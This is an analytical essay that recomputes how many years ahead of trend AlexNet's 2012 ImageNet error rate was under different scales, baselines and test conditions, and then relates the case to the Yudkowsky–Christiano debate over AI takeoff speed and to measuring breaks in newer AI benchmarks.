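AI Impacts (2020) estimates that AlexNet's score was about three, four or six years ahead of the earlier trend, depending on how one measures progress in an error rate. All three estimates fall short of the ten years at which the group starts to report a discontinuity. The calculation uses only the winning error rates from 2010 (28.2%), 2011 (25.8%) and 2012 (16.4%), so it is easy to repeat and to vary.

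### The calculation on three scales

The record plain error rate fell from 28.2% to 25.8% in the year before AlexNet, an improvement of 2.4 points. AlexNet then lowered it to 16.4%, a further 9.4 points, which would have taken 3.9 years at the earlier pace. One year had passed since the 2011 contest, so AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead of the trend, which AI Impacts rounds to three. The old trend implied an error of 23.4% in 2012 and would have reached 16.4% at about the 2015 contest.

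The second scale is the base-2 logarithm of the error rate, on which each halving of the error is one unit, whatever the starting rate. The error fell by about an eighth of a unit with the 2011 winner and by nearly two-thirds of a unit with AlexNet a year later. The third scale is the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the average number of photographs a program labels for each one it gets wrong. That number rose from 3.5 to 3.9 with the 2011 winner and then to 6.1 with AlexNet.

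| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain to 2011 | Gain to 2012 | Years of progress | Minus one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in per cent | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm (base 2) | 4.8176 | 4.6893 | 4.0356 | 0.1283 | 0.6537 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Reciprocal | 3.546 | 3.876 | 6.098 | 0.330 | 2.222 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

The base of the logarithm makes no difference, because it cancels when one gain is divided by the other.

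The scales disagree because they put different values on the same improvement. Going from 50% error to 49% and going from 2% to 1% are both gains of one point. On the logarithmic scale the second gain is 34 times as large as the first, and on the reciprocal scale it is 1,225 times as large. A little algebra gives the size of the effect here. Write a, b and c for the errors of 2010, 2011 and 2012. On the raw scale the years of progress are (b − c) ÷ (a − b). On the reciprocal scale they are

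(1/c − 1/b) ÷ (1/b − 1/a) = (b − c) ÷ (a − b) × a/c

so the reciprocal multiplies the raw answer by a/c, which is 28.2 ÷ 16.4 = 1.72. The further the error has fallen over the whole period, the more the two scales differ.

AI Impacts prefers the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate to the raw rate, because getting from 50% to 49% should be easier than halving an error of 2%. That seems right. A straight line through the raw errors, falling 2.4 points a year, would also reach zero in 2021 or 2022 and then turn negative, which is impossible. On the raw scale, even a program that made no mistakes in 2012 would have been only 25.8 ÷ 2.4 − 1 = 9.75 years ahead of trend, so no result could have reached the ten-year mark. An error of about 9.7% would have reached it on the logarithmic scale, and an error of about 13.3% on the reciprocal scale.

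The group's reason rules out the raw scale but gives no basis for choosing between the other two. When a trend is unclear, the group tends to assume steady percentage growth, which here means using the logarithm and gives four years. But the answer also depends on which quantity is assumed to grow by a steady percentage. If it is accuracy, which went from 71.8% to 74.2% and then to 83.6%, the result is worth only 2.6 years. The choice of curve can matter far more than this. In AI Impacts' figures for the tonnage of Royal Navy ships, eleven jumps of more than ten years disappear under a hyperbolic curve.

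### Which AlexNet score to use

SuperVision's other entry, with an error of 15.3%, makes the jump larger, and a single AlexNet makes it smaller.

| 2012 score | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.4%, five networks | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 15.3%, seven networks and extra images | 3.4 years | 4.9 years | 7.1 years |
| 18.2%, one network, validation images | 2.2 years | 2.9 years | 3.9 years |

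The second row overstates what the method was worth because AlexNet's result there relied on photographs that its rivals did not use. The third row understates it. Krizhevsky and colleagues note that the 2010 winner averaged the predictions of six models and that the best system of 2011 on the 2010 photographs averaged two. An average of five networks is therefore the fair comparison, and AI Impacts was right to use 16.4%.

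### The same photographs for every system

The contest changed its test photographs in both 2011 and 2012, so error rates from different years are not directly comparable. Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested one AlexNet on the 2010 photographs, which allowed a direct comparison with the 2010 winner and the later system of Sánchez and Perronnin. Their results include how often each system's first guess was wrong.

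| Measure | 2010 winner | Fisher vectors, 2011 | AlexNet | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 error | 28.2% | 25.7% | 17.0% | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 4.8 years |
| Top-1 error | 47.1% | 45.7% | 37.5% | 4.9 years | 5.6 years | 6.4 years |

The top-5 estimates are a little lower than those from the contest, mostly because the 17.0% error is for a single network rather than five averaged together. If averaging five networks lowered the error as much on these photographs as on the 2012 ones, the error would be about 15.3% and the estimates would be 3.2, 4.6 and 6.7 years.

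The jump is worth more years of progress on top-1 error than on top-5, although AlexNet avoided a smaller share of the top-1 errors (18%, compared with 34% on top-5). This is because the top-1 record improved by only 1.4 points between 2010 and 2011, and dividing a later gain by so slow a rate gives a large number of years. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the 2011 score. If Sánchez and Perronnin had scored 45.2% instead of 45.7%, the raw estimate would have been 3.1 years instead of 4.9.

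According to ImageNet's list of 2010 results, the winner, NEC-UIUC, optimised its best entry "for top-5 hit rate", which may have raised its top-1 error. If so, the team's method could have achieved a lower top-1 error than the 2010 record, progress from 2010 to 2011 was smaller than it looks, and the top-1 estimates of how many years the 2012 result was worth are too low.

Sánchez and Perronnin presented their result at a conference in June 2011, several months before the 2011 contest, so their 2.5-point gain took less than a year and AlexNet's developers had longer to improve on it. Adjusting for these dates lowers each top-5 estimate by about a year.

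### Whether the yearly tests were equally hard

Russakovsky and colleagues treat the yearly results as comparable because the scale stayed the same, but equal scale does not guarantee equal difficulty.

For the first contest, the organizers drew categories at random from ImageNet and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they added the task of drawing a box around the object, so they dropped categories with no clear outline, such as "New Zealand beach", and added others for which ImageNet already had boxes. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. Of the 1,000 categories, 639 stayed on the list from 2010 to 2014. The category with the fewest training photographs had 668 in 2010, 384 in 2011 and 732 in 2012, which ought to have made the 2012 task slightly easier.

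The dogs have the opposite effect, and three pairs of scores give an estimate of the net effect. Each pair compares a method's score from before 2012 with the score of the same or nearly the same method on the 2012 photographs.

The first pair comes from the Xerox laboratory, XRCE. Its error rose from 25.8% in 2011 to 27.1% in 2012, even though the team's note on ImageNet's results page reports an "approx. 2% improvement" on the validation images from a new way of training SVMs. With 100,000 photographs, a rise of that size cannot be due to chance. The 2012 system was not smaller either. It used half a million numbers for SIFT and as many again for colour, about the same as the laboratory's best system of 2011. The most likely explanation is that the 2012 photographs were harder. Without the new training, the team's error would have been about 27.6% if the 2% is a relative gain, or 29.1%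 if it means percentage points, which would make the 2012 test 1.8 or 3.3 points harder for this method.

Amsterdam's entry fits the same pattern. The group reports an error on the validation images about 8% lower than its 2011 system's, but its contest error fell only from 31.0% to 29.6%. If the 8% is relative, the old system would have had an error of about 32.2% on the new photographs, 1.2 points worse than in 2011. If the group meant percentage points, the old system would have done 6.6 points worse, which is hard to believe for a change of 90 categories.

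AlexNet itself provides the third pair. One network had an error of 17.0% on the 2010 test photographs and 18.2% on the 2012 validation photographs, again a difference of 1.2 points. This comparison is imperfect because Krizhevsky and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the 2010 data, so their design may have suited those photographs especially well.

| System | Before 2012 | Estimate for the 2012 photographs | Extra difficulty |
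|---|---|---|---|
| XRCE, old training method | 25.8% | 27.6% | 1.8 points |
| Amsterdam, 2011 system | 31.0% | 32.2% | 1.2 points |
| One AlexNet | 17.0% | 18.2% | 1.2 points |

A 1.2-point increase in the overall error is plausible, because the 90 new dog breeds accounted for 9,000 of the test photographs. The error would rise by that much if programs misnamed those photographs about 13 points more often than the ones they replaced.

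None of the three pairs is a controlled comparison, but all of them suggest that the 2012 test was harder. If so, AlexNet's 16.4% understates its improvement on the 2011 record. The XRCE and AlexNet pairs both imply that 16.4% on the 2012 photographs is equivalent to about 15.3% on the earlier ones, which is by coincidence the score of SuperVision's other entry. Using 15.3%, the estimates become 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years of earlier progress. The most extreme reading, which takes Amsterdam's 8% as percentage points, gives 9.7 years on the reciprocal scale.

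The contests were also not exactly a year apart. XRCE's 2010 results file has "18aug" in its name, which suggests that teams submitted in the second half of August. The 2011 deadline was extended to 20 October, and the 2012 deadline was 30 September. On those dates, the 2.4-point gain took 14 months and AlexNet's gain took 11.5. The earlier rate of progress was therefore slower than a one-year gap implies, and the estimates rise to 3.6, 5.0 and 6.9 years.

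### Whose progress counts as the trend

AI Impacts measures progress by the best result known at each date, regardless of who achieved it. This is natural for a record such as airspeed, where the same few builders compete all the time, but the leading team in the 2010 ImageNet contest did not return in 2011.

XRCE entered the contest in both 2010 and 2011 and cut its error from 33.6% to 25.8%, or 7.8 points. If that was the earlier yearly rate of progress, AlexNet's 9.4-point drop equals 9.4 ÷ 7.8 = 1.2 years of progress, which put it 0.2 years ahead of trend. The University of Tokyo's error fell by 8.6 points, which gives almost the same answer.

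| Earlier trend | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners, 28.2% to 25.8% | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| NEC-UIUC's entry before tuning, 28.8% to 25.8% | 2.1 years | 3.1 years | 4.5 years |
| XRCE, 33.6% to 25.8% | 0.2 years | 0.7 years | 1.5 years |

On this reading there was hardly any jump. An observer in late 2011 who knew little beyond XRCE's history could have expected an error of 18% to 20% the next year, not far from AlexNet's 16.4%.

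XRCE's trend did not continue, however. The laboratory barely improved in 2012, even after allowing for harder photographs, and most of its 2011 gain only closed the gap to NEC-UIUC. XRCE's rate is a fair measure of how fast one strong laboratory could improve at the time, but a poor guide to how fast the best error could fall.

The middle row of the table concerns NEC-UIUC's tuning for the contest's measure. The team entered a plain average of its models, which had an error of 28.8%, and a tuned version, which had an error of 28.2%. On the reciprocal scale, this 0.6-point difference accounts for more than one of the six years.

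Which teams entered has an even larger effect. If NEC-UIUC had not entered in 2010, XRCE would have won that year with 33.6%. The winners' trend would then have been XRCE's own, and AI Impacts' method would have put AlexNet 0.2 years ahead of it on raw error. If XRCE had instead skipped 2011, the best entry that year would have been Amsterdam and Trento's, at 31.0%, which was worse than the 2010 winner. The earlier rate of progress would have been zero, so the formula would have required dividing by zero, and AlexNet could have been called an enormous discontinuity. Both contests had strong entrants, but the published estimate of three to six years lies between these two outcomes partly because of which teams took part.

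### How long hand-designed features would have needed

Some teams continued with the older method after 2012, and their results help estimate when it would have reached 16.4% by itself. The best entry with hand-designed features in ImageNet's 2013 results was the National University of Singapore's, with an error of 22.4%.

That is 3.4 points below the 2011 record of 25.8%, a fall of 1.7 points a year. At this rate, another 6.0 points would take 3.5 years, or until the middle of 2017 counting from the contest in late 2013. AlexNet reached that error rate in 2012, about 4.5 years earlier. The estimate again depends on the scale, and also on the years used to calculate the rate.

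| Pace of the best hand-designed entry | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2013 (28.2% to 22.4%) | 4.1 years | 5.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 2011 to 2013 (25.8% to 22.4%) | 4.5 years | 5.4 years | 6.6 years |
| 2012 to 2013 (26.2% to 22.4%) | 2.6 years | 3.0 years | 3.5 years |

The errors in the last row, 26.2%, 22.4% and 16.4%, are all on the same test, because the organisers did not change the classification data after 2012. But that row relies on the gain from a single good year. The first two rows average over more time but mix photographs of different difficulty. If the 2012 test was harder than the earlier ones, these rows understate the progress of hand-designed features and overstate AlexNet's lead.

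All nine figures extrapolate beyond the last hand-designed score by between one and a half and five and a half years. Nobody can check them, since most groups moved to convolutional networks in 2013 and the older method lost its best people. Had they stayed, it might have improved faster than 1.7 points a year, or it might just as well have stalled well above 16.4%, in which case the number of years has no meaning. The one method with a real record after 2012 was still 6 points behind a year later, which agrees better with the estimate of three to six years than with XRCE's 0.2.

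### Chance in the scores

A program's error depends slightly on which photographs are in the test set. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated how much using the bootstrap. They drew a random sample as large as the test set from its photographs, allowing repeats, and computed the program's error on that sample. They repeated this at least 20,000 times and kept the middle 99.9% of the results.

| 2012 entry | Error | 99.9% interval |
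|---|---|---|
| SuperVision, supplied images | 16.42% | 16.04–16.80% |
| University of Tokyo | 26.17% | 25.71–26.65% |
| Oxford | 26.98% | 26.53–27.43% |
| XRCE/INRIA | 27.06% | 26.60–27.52% |
| Amsterdam | 29.58% | 29.09–30.04% |

Even the top of SuperVision's interval is 8.9 points below the bottom of Tokyo's. Oxford and XRCE/INRIA are too close together to rank.

The organisers published confidence intervals only for 2012 to 2014, but the usual formula for a proportion reproduces theirs closely. For an error e on N photographs, the standard error is √(e(1 − e)/N). With e = 0.164 and N = 100,000, this is 0.12 percentage points. A 99.9% interval extends 3.29 standard errors either side, from 16.0% to 16.8%. The same formula gives standard errors of 0.12 points for the 2010 winner and 0.14 for the 2011 winner.

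Those are tiny beside a gap of 9.4 points. They are less tiny beside 2.4 points, which is the number everything else is divided by. The difference between the 2010 and 2011 scores is 2.4 give or take about 0.35 at the 95% level, an uncertainty of 15%, whereas the uncertainty in AlexNet's gain is only 4%. Carried through the calculation, chance in the choice of photographs leaves these ranges:

| Scale | Estimate | 95% range |
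|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 2.9 years | 2.3–3.7 |
| Logarithm | 4.1 years | 3.3–5.0 |
| Reciprocal | 5.7 years | 4.7–7.0 |

The ranges cover only one kind of chance variation. They don't account for which teams entered, changes in the categories, or the variation from retraining the same system from a different random start. The last of these is probably small for an average of five networks.

### What two earlier points can establish

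Two points give the average rate of change between two dates but not the shape of the trend, which AI Impacts calls "entirely ambiguous" in this case. They also can't be used to estimate how much the yearly gain usually varies. A line always fits two points exactly, so the fit doesn't test whether the trend is linear.

The finding that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead holds for the scores teams actually achieved and for most reasonable substitutions, but it is less secure than the estimates suggest. All three scales would have passed ten years if XRCE's winning 2011 entry had scored 27.3% instead of 25.8%, and the reciprocal scale would have done so at 26.7%. Differences of that size between strong teams were ordinary. In 2012, three laboratories using Fisher vectors finished between 26.2% and 27.1%.

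The later hand-designed scores give some idea of how much progress varied from year to year. The best hand-designed system had an error of 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011, 26.2% in 2012 and 22.4% in 2013. The error therefore fell by 2.4 points, rose by 0.4 and fell by 3.8, an average fall of 1.9 points a year. Three changes are too few for a proper estimate of the spread, and the middle one is distorted because the test changed between 2011 and 2012. Even at the fastest of these rates, 3.8 points a year, AlexNet's fall of 9.4 points was worth about two and a half years of progress.

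## What the AlexNet case says about sudden progress in AI

AlexNet comes up in arguments about the future of AI because it led many researchers to take up deep learning, the approach behind today's leading systems. If performance also jumped in 2012, later advances might be sudden too, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work. AlexNet is weaker evidence for sudden change if error rates were already falling and 2012 was only a fast year.

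### The takeoff debate

"Takeoff" is the usual name for the period in which AI would go from modest effects to transforming the world. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson argued that it would be gradual, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that it would be sudden. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has since taken over Hanson's side.

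In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expects a continuous, widespread acceleration rather than a breakthrough within a small group, because someone will build a slightly worse version of any powerful AI before anyone builds the full version. His measurable prediction is that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now.

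AlexNet partly resembles a small-group breakthrough, since three people at one university built it. But it had no comparable effect on the economy, and other groups overtook it within a year. The case can only illustrate how performance on a technical task may change when a new method arrives.

AI Impacts studied sudden technological progress because a large jump to advanced AI would be more likely than gradual progress to come sooner than people predicted, shift power sharply and be dangerous. Its researchers wanted to know how often other technologies had jumped, as a starting point for judging how likely AI is to do the same.

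### Thirty-eight trends

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Its researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, searched the web for steep graphs, and offered money. Discover magazine reported payments of $50 to $500 for strong historical examples. The researchers then looked for data on each suggestion and dropped many for lack of it. AI Impacts had no formal procedure for choosing cases and expected its collection to contain more jumps than a random one would, so it treats its counts as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are.

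The group gives no reason for setting its threshold at ten years. Discover's article already included the cut-offs of ten and a hundred years, at a time when the group had listed only two large jumps, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. So the researchers did not choose the threshold to exclude AlexNet.

By 2020, the researchers had completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump that put a record ten or more years ahead of the trend, and 15 contained a jump of a hundred years or more. The researchers counted 88 jumps of at least ten years, which came from only 63 events because one invention can break several records. They judged that ten events had clearly put a record more than a century ahead of a well-established trend.

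One of the ten was the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858. Grace (2020), in a summary of the study, writes that the cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, while the fastest ships took over a week. For short messages, this was a jump of more than 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Ships were still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, so the cable brought no progress for long messages. The size of AlexNet's jump also depends on the measure, though much less.

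Image recognition is among the 18 trends without a ten-year jump. Grace describes AlexNet as "only a few years ahead" of the earlier trend, and adds that this trend was very short. The study's other AI trend, the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, had no ten-year jump either. It was so smooth that a point four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. The estimates of AlexNet's lead, at three, four and six years, are about that size or larger, so it was a notable departure for an AI trend, though not compared with the jumps for telegraphs and bombs.

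The kind of quantity measured also mattered. AI Impacts distinguished between measures of how well a thing does its job, such as the cotton a worker can clean in a day, and mere features, such as the size of a ship.

| Kind of trend | Trends | Trends with a ten-year jump | Number of such jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 13 | 73 |
| Technical features, such as the brightness of a lamp | 8 | 4 | 8 |
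| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 5 |

Image classification error seems closest to the performance group, where jumps were rare. They may be rare there because people work hard and continuously on performance, leaving few easy gains for a newcomer. By contrast, few builders were trying to make the largest possible ship, so one unusually ambitious engineer could put the record centuries ahead. Six trends are too few to establish this, and Grace leaves open whether jumps come more easily where people care less.

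A threshold in years is also harder to reach in some fields than in others. On the logarithmic scale, AlexNet would have needed an error of about 9.7% to be ten years ahead. The contest's winning error fell from 11.7% in 2013 to 6.7% in 2014, passing that level two years after AlexNet. Each year here means a year of progress at the 2010–2011 pace. Progress then sped up, so a jump of four such years doesn't mean that rivals needed four years to catch up.

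### Old parts and a new score

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff in a series of text chats. One of Yudkowsky's main points was that a new system can share almost all its parts with an earlier one and still do far better. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players of the board game Go, contained little that was new in his view, but it broke the trend in computer Go. His other examples included humans and chimpanzees, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

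AlexNet is not among the examples he gave in reply to Christiano's essay, but it fits the argument well. Of its main ingredients, only dropout was new in 2012. Yet no other team's entry in the first three contests had an error below 25.8%, so the contest results include no intermediate stage between the old method and AlexNet.

Grace describes how such a gap can open without a jump in any single technology. Aeroplanes got faster year by year from 1903, but they could not set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When one did so in 1919, it averaged around four times the speed of the fastest liner. The Wright brothers' first plane was about as fast as the record liner of 1909, so with enough range it would have been only some six years ahead of the ships. Because earlier planes lacked that range, sixteen years of gains in speed showed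 up in the record at once.

Grace does not apply this to AlexNet, though the parallel is easy to draw. Convolutional networks had been improving on digits, Chinese characters and traffic signs, where they won contests in 2011. Classifying varied photographs of objects required much more labelled data and computation, so that progress could not show up in the ImageNet record until someone had both.

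If this is right, someone who followed both methods could have seen the change coming. Grace makes the same point about missiles. Their speed was rising faster than that of planes, and a missile that could cross an ocean would have to be much faster than a plane. AlexNet would have been harder to forecast because nobody had entered a large convolutional network in the 2010 or 2011 contest. Forecasters would have had to extrapolate from results on easier images.

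### Why few people working on a problem leaves room for jumps

In the 2021 exchange, Christiano gave AlexNet as the main example of deep learning's early prototypes, which he thought changed people's opinions very quickly. He thought more recent advances had been bigger but less surprising. He described image recognition, along with translation and self-driving cars, as "a long slog" without big jumps, and argued that jumps come in areas where few people work. He expects firms to be spending enormous sums on AI by the time it can transform the economy, which would leave little for a small group to discover suddenly.

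The number of teams in the ImageNet classification task tripled from 2012 to 2013. If more competitors made individual advances smaller, the yearly cuts in error should have shrunk after that, but they stayed about as large as AlexNet's until 2015. The results did become easier to predict. A forecast for 2012 based only on the 9% cut of 2011 would have been far off, while expecting each later year to resemble the one before would have worked reasonably well until 2016.

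For comparison, Christiano made a rough estimate for Go in much the same way as AI Impacts did for AlexNet. He measured strength in Elo points, a rating in which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. AlphaGo's successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and the earlier rate was about 200 points a year:

3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress

Since about five years had passed, the program was 11 years ahead. Christiano reduced this to about ten years because the program played on more powerful computers and because games between versions of the same program tend to inflate ratings. That lead is roughly twice AlexNet's.

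His explanation for Go, that a large laboratory had taken over from individual programmers, does not work for AlexNet. Krizhevsky trained it at his parents' house on two graphics cards, and it beat established laboratories, including Xerox's. Money and staff cannot account for the jump of 2012, so it must have come from a difference in method. Gradualists have more trouble with this case, because a rival could not have prevented the jump by spending heavily on the older method. Their best answer is that in 2012 hardly anyone was spending heavily on either method.

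### Trends drawn in hindsight

Yudkowsky also objected that people who like smooth graphs can look back after any surprise and find a measure on which it was predictable. This is easy to do with the ImageNet record. Fitting a constant rate of decline to the logarithms of all eight winning errors from 2010 to 2017 gives a cut of 33% a year.

| Year | Winning error | Steady cut of 33% a year |
|---|---|---|
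| 2010 | 28.2% | 33.7% |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 22.6% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 15.1% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 10.1% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 4.6% |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 3.1% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 2.0% |

AlexNet's error was slightly higher than this steady trend line implies, and the unusual result was the slow progress of 2011. Someone who saw only the finished graph could reasonably conclude that image recognition had improved smoothly for eight years.

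In 2011, nobody could have drawn a trend line that included the scores from after AlexNet, and the two scores then available implied that error was falling by 9% a year. The later scores also came from networks modelled on AlexNet or developed from it, so a trend line that includes them reflects AlexNet's influence and can't show whether 2012 was a jump. AI Impacts avoided this mistake by calculating the earlier rate of improvement from the 2010 and 2011 scores alone. It chose its three scales years afterwards, but it published the results for all of them.

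Christiano's defence relied on forecasts and graphs from before the event. The graph of Go programs he used dated from 2014, two years before AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. No such graph existed for ImageNet before AlexNet, because the contest was only two years old.

### Surprise is a separate question

People's surprise at an advance can be a poor guide to its size. Christiano estimated that the first strong version of AlphaGo was four or five levels above the programs of four years earlier. The usual gain was about one level a year, so this was close to trend. He credited its successor with another eight levels. Yudkowsky doubted this way of measuring but still thought the successor might have been the greater achievement, though he remembered the first version as the bigger shock. By the time the successor appeared, a program had already beaten a professional, so people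 were prepared for further progress.

Grace found that older inventions regarded as breakthroughs also often produced no jump in the data. For example, deaths from syphilis in the United States were already falling steeply before doctors used penicillin widely.

Observers could be surprised by AlexNet's error rate or by its method. Extending the trend in winning scores from 2010 and 2011 would have given an expected error of about 23.4%, seven points too high. Vision researchers who doubted neural networks would have been surprised to see one win by even half a point. Someone who had followed the Swiss group's results had less reason to be surprised by the method, though perhaps as much reason to be surprised by the margin.

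Reactions from the time fit this distinction. Girshick and colleagues, recalling the debate at the October 2012 workshop, described doubts about how far the result would carry over to other tasks, but no dispute about whether the error rate was real. A year later Jitendra Malik, who had been sceptical, was using AlexNet in his own work.

Companies also responded quickly. In March 2013, five months after the workshop, Google bought the small company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had formed. Facebook hired Yann LeCun to lead a new AI laboratory that December. These decisions show how much the companies valued the researchers and their methods, but they are weak evidence that AlexNet's result surprised them. Google had already trained its own billion-weight network before the contest, so its managers may have needed little persuading that large networks were worth pursuing.

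Forecasts with specific dates would measure surprise better. After their exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano each estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano first put it below 4% and later at 8%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores. Yudkowsky had given that outcome at least twice the probability Christiano had, which is modest evidence in his favour. It would take several more such cases to make the evidence strong. Nobody is known to have written down a probability for the 2012 ImageNet result beforehand.

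### Finding breaks in newer records

Researchers who track AI today often look for a change in the rate of progress instead of a single jump. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into one Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

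AI Impacts' formula would barely register this change. After one year at the new rate, the index would have gained 15 points, equal to 15 ÷ 8 = 1.9 years of progress at the earlier rate, and would be only 0.9 years ahead of trend. Each new model adds a few points, and none has to stand out. After five years, though, the index would be more than four years ahead. Series B in the invented example follows the same pattern, which a test for jumps alone would miss.

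A change of slope takes more data to detect than a jump. A common method is to fit two straight lines that meet at some date, try every possible date, and keep the one that leaves the smallest errors. This method estimates four unknowns (the starting level, two slopes and the date of the break). With four scores or fewer, the lines can pass through every point, so a good fit is not evidence of a break. The ImageNet contest had produced three winning scores by the end of 2012, too few to tell a jump from the start of a faster trend.

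Some recent tests will have equally short records. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which left almost no room for improvement. Epoch AI had replaced the problems with a corrected set in between, so the two scores come from different tests, as do the ImageNet scores from 2011 and 2012.

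Combining many tests into an index makes a longer series possible, because new tests can replace old ones as scores approach the maximum. But the index depends on how its makers choose the tests and put their scores on a common scale, and averaging can hide a sudden gain on one task, such as classifying photographs.
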